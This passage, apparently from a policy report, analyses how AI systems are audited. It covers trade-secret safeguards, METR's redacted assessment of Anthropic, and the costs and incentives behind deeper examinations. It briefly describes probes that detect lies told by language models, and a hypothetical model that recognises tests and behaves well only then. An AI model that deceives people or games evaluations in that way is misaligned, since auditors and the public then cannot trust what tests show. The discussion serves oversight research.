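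Casper and colleagues propose publishing what access the auditor had and which methods it used. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change, and that an auditor who is refused access without good reason should count the refusal against the company. These measures help experts more than customers, who will mostly see the assurance level. It would be safer to forbid companies to quote the level without also stating the finding, the version examined and what the auditor did not examine. A notice might read: "AAL-1 audit of version 3, March. In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor did not examine versions used inside the company."

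## Protecting secrets and private data during an examination

Safeguards can make an examiner's otherwise disproportionate request reasonable. Much of the burden of handing over a secret is the risk that someone will leak or misuse it, so reducing that risk also reduces the burden.

Suppose the CV vendor would lose $2 million if a competitor got its ranking code. If emailing the code to an examiner carries a one in 50 chance of a leak, the expected loss is $40,000. If the examiner reads the code in a locked room and the chance is one in 2,000, the expected loss is $1,000, plus perhaps $5,000 for the room and a supervisor. If seeing the code is worth $20,000 to the examination, that justifies the expected cost of using the room but not of sending the code by email.

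Safeguards can also make an examination less useful. For example, an examiner who is allowed to read code but not run it will answer fewer questions. Before accepting a safeguard, an examiner should check what work it would still allow.

### From promises to secure hardware

These safeguards run roughly from weakest to strongest, and an examiner can combine them.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What work it prevents |
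|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality terms | Anything the examiner learns, if people keep their word | Publishing the evidence; consulting outside colleagues |
| Protective order limited to outside lawyers and experts | Trade secrets, from the other side's staff | Asking the client to help interpret a document |
| Source-code review on an isolated computer | Code, from copying | Running the code, or using tools the order doesn't allow |
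| On-site reading | Records of any kind, from leaving the building | Long analysis; comparison with outside data |
| De-identified samples | The people in the records | Tracing one person's case; studying traits that the process removed |
| Secure hardware | The weights from the examiner, and the test questions from the developer | Any test the two sides did not approve in advance |

Confidentiality terms depend on the examiner's habits. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within one project. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, because enough denials would reveal what it does have. Staff may use only public information when commenting on a developer, so those who know the most about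 it often face the tightest limits on discussing it.

Attackers can also target a careful examiner. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near-misses. A developer can therefore reasonably ask about an examiner's security before sharing anything valuable.

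In US litigation, Rule 26(c) lets a judge issue a protective order, for good cause, saying that a party need not reveal a trade secret or need reveal it only in a specified way. Many orders have two tiers. The other side's employees may read some lower-tier documents, but only its outside lawyers and approved experts may read upper-tier ones. Employees are excluded from the upper tier because even an honest one can't forget a competitor's plans. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), an appeals court upheld an order that kept a company's in-house lawyer from reading a competitor's trade secrets, because he also advised his employer on matters such as contracts and marketing. An independent consultant could read them instead.

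If the applicant with the age complaint sued the CV vendor, an order like this might let her lawyer and a statistician, but not her, read the scoring rules. That would probably do her little harm. She should still be able to read her own record, because she is the person most likely to notice a mistake in it.

Software cases often have stricter rules for source code. Under the model order that the federal court in northern California publishes for patent cases, the reviewer reads the code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. The reviewer may ask for limited paper copies for court filings and expert reports. The code's owner may watch the reviewer, but only to prevent unauthorised copying. Because code alone reveals little about a trained model, an order for an AI case should also specify whether the reviewer may run the model and which analysis tools the computer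 will have.

Messages, logs and test records can be protected in the same way, by having auditors read them on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The other auditors then have to trust their colleagues' account of it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. The auditor should write the instructions for the summary and have at least one person compare a few of its passages with the originals, particularly if the developer's own model wrote it.

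De-identification, one of the safeguards in the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs, can remove information an examiner needs. If the CV vendor deletes graduation dates to hide applicants' identities, an auditor cannot use the records to look for age bias. Replacing each date with a five-year band would make most applicants harder to identify while still letting the auditor look for that bias.

Secure hardware lets the developer and the examiner run a test without showing each other their secrets. They first agree on a testing program. A special processor encrypts the program's memory so the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a hash of the program to prove which one is running. After checking the hash, the developer releases the key to its encrypted weights and the examiner releases the key to its test questions, and only the results leave the machine.

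OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but on material that was not secret. The trial is some evidence that the method works, though a developer may still hesitate to trust the method with its best model.

The developer has some reason to hesitate. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from widely used secure processors. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a developer that hosts the test could in principle read the examiner's questions, and an examiner that hosts it could steal the weights. Putting the machine in a data centre that neither controls would be safer.

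The two sides can also limit how much data leaves the machine. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If only 10 megabytes of results can leave each day, smuggling out the weights would take about 38 years. The main drawback is that the examiner can't easily follow up a surprising result, because each new test needs the developer's approval.

### Who may read the European Commission's file

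Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 covers both the European Commission's access to models and a developer's access to the evidence against it. Once the Commission sends a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file, which may contain other companies' secrets. Suppose the CV vendor complains about the laboratory whose model it uses and supports the complaint with its customer list and prices. The laboratory has a right to answer the complaint, but its sales team should not see the vendor's prices.

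Under Article 8, the laboratory receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read all the documents on the file without redactions, on terms the Commission sets. None of them may be employees of the laboratory. They may not tell their client what the documents contain, and may use them only in this case or related ones under the AI Act. If they go to work for the laboratory or another company in the same markets during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, but this rule does not stop them from taking the job.

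Even these readers cannot see some material. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, so a laboratory may never see the panel's discussion of its model. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold or partly redact other documents, but only after deciding that the harm of disclosure to whoever supplied the document would outweigh the document's importance for the laboratory's right to be heard. A description of an unfixed security flaw in another company's product might qualify.

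The outside readers have one week to request a redacted version they can share with their client, or permission to add more readers. They have to show that what they request is indispensable to the laboratory's defence. A week seems very short if the file includes source code or thousands of test records.

Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document or passage, supply a clearly redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a real secret if there is an overriding interest, but it must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret.

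A US protective order also relies on outside lawyers and experts, but it usually protects the company under examination from the party examining it. Article 8 mainly protects others who gave documents to the Commission, by limiting what the company under examination can see, since the Commission's investigators already have the whole file. In US cases, a company typically labels its own documents. It has to justify a label only if the other side challenges it, and a judge who is not investigating anyone settles the dispute. Under Article 8, the Commission decides whether evidence in its own case is too sensitive to show, and a laboratory that disagrees would have to go to the EU courts.

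### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had deep access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but very little of the evidence was published. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to test unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

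The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

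Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

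Readers can check how much the estimate depends on METR's assumptions and compare it with public benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models, but they can't check all the evidence behind the team's overall judgement or how it reached its figure for AI's share. Some of the evidence they can see is weak, such as informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the company's models were clearly not improving 12 times as fast.

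METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two.

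That difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

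### Whether Anthropic was right to redact so much

Details of how Anthropic sped up its research could help its competitors do the same. This would cost Anthropic money, and could also speed up a technology that its chief executive wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

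But Anthropic's commercial interests and its safety argument both favour secrecy here, so an outsider cannot tell which explains a particular redaction. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement only weakly confirms them, because investors might welcome news that its models are improving faster.

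On 4 December Anthropic declined to give the redacted material to a UK parliamentary committee. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee's chair that the information was too sensitive, but conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess, but did not offer to let the committee read the material in confidence. Letting two of the committee's advisers read the report at Anthropic's offices would have been far less risky than publishing it, since the committee does not compete with Anthropic.

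Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that secrecy also keeps researchers from developing safety standards, because they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm. An accountant can publish an opinion without publishing the company's ledgers because other accountants know which checks the opinion should rest on. Researchers have not agreed on checks for measuring AI's effect on research, so they need to see the evidence to improve the method.

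METR has sometimes published reports that depended much less on hidden evidence. In October 2025, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. In November, by contrast, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

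In October, Anthropic announced terms that may let METR reveal more in future. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The November assessment began in August, before these terms were announced, and Anthropic could redact anything from it that was not already public. The new categories would be an improvement if they kept Anthropic from removing most of the key evidence again.

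### When protection becomes obstruction

A developer hiding a fault can give the same reasons for a restriction as one protecting a secret. The examiner therefore has to judge the restriction by how it affects the examination, and ask for a change that protects the secret while letting the examination continue.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Redactions come without reasons | The developer describes and justifies each one, or the passage loses its protection, as it can under Article 9 |
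| The examiner may not reveal that anything is missing | The contract lets the examiner disclose redactions and say whether its conclusions depend on them |
| The examiner may not take notes | The notes stay in a locked cabinet on site, and the developer checks only pages that leave |
| The developer watches the tests | A supervisor may watch for copying but cannot see the questions, and the developer switches off any logs that would record them |
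| Every document has the strictest label | The developer justifies a random sample of labels, and the examiner challenges the rest if many fail |
| The reading room is rarely open | The deadline moves back until the examiner has had enough hours |
| A new restriction follows an awkward question | The contract fixes the restrictions at the start, and someone independent rules on any additions |

Some of these restrictions may be legal. Illinois, for example, will let developers restrict an auditor's notes. An auditor who accepts such a limit should state it in the report, next to any finding it affects.

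It is easy to check whether the examiner has enough time. Reading 50,000 pages at one minute a page takes about 833 hours. Two people sharing the work in a room open ten hours a week would need about 42 weeks, so a three-month deadline would leave most of the pages unread.

Checking whether redactions are justified requires someone who can read the redacted text. Suppose a report contains 200 redactions, 50 of them unjustified. If an independent reviewer picks 20 at random, the chance of missing all 50 unjustified ones is less than half of 1 per cent. The reviewer needs to know the field well enough to recognise what competitors already know. The reviewer can publish the number of unjustified redactions without revealing any secrets.

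## Working out whether a deeper examination is worth its cost

An examiner who has finished one round of work has to decide whether to pay for another. Going deeper is worth the money when

p × L × d × m > C

- **p** is the chance that the system has a serious fault nobody has found.
- **L** is the loss that fault would cause.
- **d** is the added chance that the deeper examination finds it.
- **m** is the share of the loss that people avoid once they know about it.
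- **C** is the added cost, including delay, the exposure of secrets and false alarms.

The left side is the expected loss that the deeper examination would prevent. The examiner rarely knows p, so it is often easier to calculate the value of p at which the two sides are equal, C ÷ (L × d × m), and judge whether the true value is likely to be higher.

Money already spent on an examination should not affect the decision to go deeper. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, point out that a judge deciding whether to allow more discovery should ignore what the parties have spent so far. For this reason, they expect companies with many documents to raise proportionality early. Likewise, a developer that has paid $400,000 for an audit has no better case for refusing the next stage than one that has paid nothing.

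### What examinations cost

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, so moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 adds at least $400,000 to $700,000. They think automation and reusable tools could lower these costs, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise.

Running a set of tests costs far less than an audit. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, cost between $43 and $3,272 per model to run. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, nine models made 3,069 attempts for $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. An AI program can also check whether the tests are sound. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost at about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark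 of 500 tasks.

Most of the price of a basic audit is probably for skilled people's time. Computing can still be expensive when investigators must search a huge number of records, as with the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates predate the Act's final text and cover a company's cost of meeting the rules, under which the vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself. It would cost extra for an outsider to repeat the vendor's tests.

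### A frontier model and a hiring tool

All the inputs in these two cases are illustrative. For a frontier model, suppose a fault would cause a loss of $1 billion, the amount of property damage above which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treats a risk as catastrophic. Suppose also that an AAL-2 audit is 20 percentage points more likely than an AAL-1 audit to find the fault, and that finding it would avoid half the loss. If there is a fault, the AAL-2 audit would then save an average of $100 million more than the AAL-1 audit (1 billion × 0.2 × 0.5). At an added cost of $0.7 million, it pays for itself if the chance of a fault is above 0.7 per cent.

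Suppose 50 employers use the hiring tool to rank 100,000 applications a year, and a flaw unfairly pushes 1 per cent of them down the list. If each of those 1,000 applicants loses $2,000 on average, the total loss is $2 million. With the same d and m, a deeper audit would save $200,000 if there is a fault. An audit costing $0.7 million would therefore cost more than it saves, even if the vendor's tool is certain to be faulty.

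With the same d and m, a $20,000 test with sample CVs pays for itself once the chance of a fault exceeds 10 per cent. In practice d may be higher, because an examiner can measure a gap between two groups well from outputs alone. If the test has a 60 per cent chance of finding a fault that is there, it pays for itself once the chance of a fault exceeds 3.3 per cent.

### Which input decides the answer

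The next table changes one input at a time in the frontier case and shows how likely a fault must be for the deeper audit to be worth its cost. With the original inputs, the chance must be above 0.7 per cent.

| Input | Less favourable value | Audit pays above | More favourable value | Audit pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | $100 million | 7% | $10 billion | 0.07% |
| Added chance of finding the fault (d) | 0.05 | 2.8% | 0.5 | 0.28% |
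| Share of loss avoided (m) | 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.9 | 0.39% |
| Added cost (C) | $5 million | 5% | $0.4 million | 0.4% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so those with the widest ranges of plausible values matter most. Here those are the loss and p. The audit is worth paying for at every value in the table if the chance of a fault is 8 per cent, and at none of them if it is 0.05 per cent. Between those two estimates, negotiating the auditor's fee is mostly unproductive unless the two sides roughly agree on how bad a failure could be.

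In the hiring case, whether the audit is worth its cost depends on the number of applicants. If the same flawed tool ranked 10 million applications a year, the loss would be $200 million, and the threshold above which the $0.7 million audit would pay for itself would be 3.5 per cent. This is another reason for authorities to ask vendors how many people their tools rank.

The auditor's fee can also be the smaller part of C. Suppose the deeper audit has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm that delays a release by two weeks and costs the developer $20 million in sales. That adds $1 million to the expected cost and raises the break-even chance from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent. But if customers buy from a competitor during those two weeks, most of the developer's loss is offset by gains to others, and a regulator should count only the net loss.

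The share of the loss avoided, m, depends on whether anyone has to act on the finding. An auditor might find a weak safeguard in March, but the company may be free to leave it in place until the next annual audit. If the weakness causes harm in June, m may be close to zero. Requiring the company to fix serious faults by a deadline could then be worth more than deeper access.

### How much a deeper look adds

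Goyal and colleagues provide some experimental evidence about d. They tested how well a small program could tell whether a large language model's reply was a lie, varying how many transcripts the program learned from and how many of the model's internal layers it had access to. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, it scored 0.90 on average, where 0.5 is chance. With the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

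An auditor paying for access one layer at a time should therefore have stopped after the first. The scores measure how well the program separates lies from honest replies, not how often an audit finds a serious fault, so they are not values of d. But they suggest that the first step inside a model can be worth much more than the next. The gain varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, because the program could already do well with Gemma's text.

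The program did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned from to 0.67 on others. For one kind, deeper access made the program slightly worse, perhaps because it had learned details peculiar to its training examples. An auditor looking for an unknown danger should assume a lower d than a detection method's published scores suggest.

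A second examiner also adds less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns about this when an AI auditor runs on the same underlying model as the system it checks. Suppose the developer's tests and the auditor's tests each miss 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the auditor finds 70 per cent of what the developer missed. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 per cent. The auditor then finds only 35 per cent of what the developer missed, so d halves even though the auditor still misses 30 per cent of faults overall.

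The people who know most about these inputs have reasons to misstate them. Gelbach and Kobayashi explain that in discovery, the requesting party gains by exaggerating how much the material matters, and the responding party gains by playing it down. The responding party also sorts its own documents, and it saves money by sorting them carelessly, which leaves the other side with more irrelevant pages and fewer useful ones. A developer can do the same to an auditor, which lowers d and raises C. An examiner should be wary when a developer argues that the next batch of documents would reveal as little as the last.

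### Buying a better estimate of p

The rule depends on the chance of a serious fault, which the examiner can only estimate, but a cheap first look can improve the estimate. Suppose the examiner of the frontier model thinks that chance is 1 per cent. Going straight to the audit has an expected benefit of $1 million and costs $0.7 million, for a net gain of $300,000.

The examiner could first spend a few days and $20,000 checking a random sample of the developer's test records. Suppose this check raises a warning for 60 per cent of models with a serious fault and 10 per cent of models without one. Among 1,000 such models, ten would have a serious fault. The check would raise a warning for six of them and for 99 of the other 990. After a warning, the chance of a fault is 6 in 105, or 5.7 per cent, which is well above the 0.7 per cent break-even point, so the full audit is worthwhile. After a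 clean result, the chance is 4 in 895, or about 0.45 per cent, which is below the break-even point, so the examiner can stop.

The examiner now pays for the full audit only about one time in ten. The expected benefit falls to $600,000 because the first look misses four faults in ten, but the expected cost, including the first look, falls to $93,500. The net gain rises from $300,000 to about $506,000.

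A first look is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the examiner instead uses a short set of tests, and the model detects that most of them are tests and behaves well, so they flag only 15 per cent of faulty models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent, which is still above the break-even point. The examiner should therefore carry out the deeper examination whatever the tests show, and the $20,000 spent on them is wasted.

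### Deaths, rights and other things without a price

L has to be expressed in money to apply the rule, but the worst failures kill people or violate their rights. The RAISE Act treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion in property damage, or $20 million a person, though the legislators were presumably not trying to set a price. US agencies typically value each death a regulation prevents at a little over $10 million. At either figure, a failure that killed thousands of people would justify a very expensive audit even if it were quite unlikely.

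The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require licensed verifiers to make a similar comparison, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill does not put a value on a life either, so two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Gelbach and Kobayashi suggest break-even analysis for values like these, an idea they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The decision-maker works out how large the harm would have to be to justify the cost, instead of pricing the harm itself. For the $0.7 million audit of the hiring tool, with a 5 per cent chance of a fault and the usual d and m, the loss would have to be at least $140 million (0.7 million ÷ 0.005). If the fault affects 1,000 applicants, that is $140,000 each, which seems too much for a lower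 place on a list. If it affects 100,000, it is $1,400 each, and many people would consider unlawful age discrimination at least that serious.

This works well when the answer is clear but poorly when it is close, because people's intuitions differ. Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, has argued against using it as a general method. It is still better than leaving rights out of the calculation, which amounts to valuing them at zero.

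Comparing total costs and benefits also counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. Gelbach and Kobayashi imagine a plaintiff who is certain to win $1 million if the defendant spends $2 million on discovery. A judge who refuses the discovery because it costs more than the claim is worth saves the defendant money by denying the plaintiff something she is owed. They call this a choice about distribution, which comparing the totals cannot settle. The same choice arises when a vendor would have to spend more to retrieve a rejected applicant's records than the applicant lost.

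### Losses that fall on other people

A company deciding how closely to examine its own model will naturally count the losses it expects to bear itself. If the frontier developer would pay for only a tenth of the $1 billion loss, because some victims cannot sue or because it would go bankrupt first, its break-even chance is 7 per cent rather than 0.7 per cent. If it believes the actual chance is 2 per cent, it will turn down an audit that is well worth having for everyone else.

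Costs can fall on other people too. A party requesting discovery pays little, while the other side pays to answer, so requesters have an incentive to ask for too much. A regulator that does not pay for a developer's staff time has the same incentive. These two effects pull in opposite directions, and Gelbach and Kobayashi say theory alone cannot settle whether the result is too much litigation or too little.

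In their example, a pedestrian injured beside a building site sues for $100,000. Extensive discovery would cost the builder $30,000 and raise the pedestrian's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. That increase is worth $25,000 to her, less than the builder's cost, so a judge who considered only the two parties might refuse the discovery.

The answer changes if the judge considers what the builder did before the accident. The builder could have protected the pavement and prevented the injury for $40,000. It is overconfident, and thinks it has only a 10 per cent chance of losing in court, or 15 per cent after extensive discovery. Without extensive discovery, it expects an injury to cost it $25,000, with $10,000 in damages and $15,000 in other legal costs. With extensive discovery, it expects to pay $60,000. It will therefore pay for protection only if it expects extensive discovery. If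 judges refused a request that cost $5,000 more than it was worth to the plaintiff, they would cause a $100,000 injury that the builder could have prevented for $40,000.

In Gelbach and Kobayashi's example, which they call "highly contrived", the builder takes care because discovery is expensive, not because of what it might reveal, so a fine of the same size would work equally well. The more useful point for AI is that developers may behave differently if they expect to be examined. The rule at the start of this section leaves out that benefit. Examining one developer thoroughly may lead five others to fix their monitoring, and a regulator with any evidence of this effect should count it in favour of the examination.

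### Who pays the bill

An examination can benefit society by more than it costs and still be more than the company can afford. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and 25 per cent if it is $2 million. Laws that apply only above a revenue threshold spare small companies this expense. A $20,000 sample test would be 1 per cent of the smaller company's revenue, but its 50 customers could split the cost at $400 each. They may have good reason to, since a court could hold them responsible for discrimination.

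According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York requires large developers to pay a pro rata share of the operating expenses of their regulator, a new office in the state's financial services department. The provision does not specify what the shares are proportional to, which could matter a great deal to the smallest of these developers. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and there are eight large developers with a combined revenue of $200 billion. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $1.25 million, or 0.25 per cent of its revenue, if the shares were equal, but $25,000 if they were proportional to revenue.

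### When the examined company pays the examiner

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* says that most third-party audits of algorithms work this way. It ranks them below audits in which someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

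The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state regulator. Half the plants kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

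- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The changes cut false passes by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

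Plants in Gujarat often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. This happened even though auditors already needed certification, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. A low price can be a warning sign for buyers of AI audits too. If a careful AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, an offer to do one for $30,000 is a reason to ask whether the auditor will do all the work.

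Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes did the most, because they introduced all four together. The changes would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney again a few weeks later, but a second team may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning auditors at random requires several competent ones, and for some dangers there may be only one or two. Repeating a fifth of an auditor's tests looks like the easiest part to adopt, since most tests of a model can be run again on the same version.

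Limiting how much an auditor earns from one client is difficult for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often worry when one client pays more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent. It could take on other work, but advising the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

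Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and the businesses that use the models. Insurers want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they might pay little attention to a disaster that their policies exclude. A levy avoids this problem if somebody independent of the developers chooses the auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one source, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they would rule out payment by the developer at AAL-3.

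The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let developers pay for their annual audits, though neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. It is stricter with the licensed verifiers of the largest developers, who would have to report where their money comes from and could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to document the problems they find, regardless of who pays them.

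An evaluator that takes no fee still has some conflict of interest, because it needs the developer's permission to see the next model and may hesitate to publish something that would lead the developer to refuse. A legal right of access would address this better than any change in who pays.

### Too few examiners

The shortage of qualified examiners may limit deeper examination more than money does. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A levy like New York's can fund higher salaries, but at first it will mostly move experts from one examiner to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic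 researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills.

When staff are scarce, an examination has to be worth more than anything else the same people could do. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Suppose a regulator could use those weeks for either the frontier audit or 28 one-week sample tests of hiring tools. If each tool has a 15 per cent chance of a serious flaw, each test prevents an expected loss of $30,000 at a cost of $20,000, so the 28 tests have a net gain of $280,000. The frontier audit has to gain at least as much, which raises its break-even chance from 0.7 to 0.98 per cent. A regulator that puts the chance at 0.8 per cent should test the hiring tools this year and hire someone to examine the frontier model.
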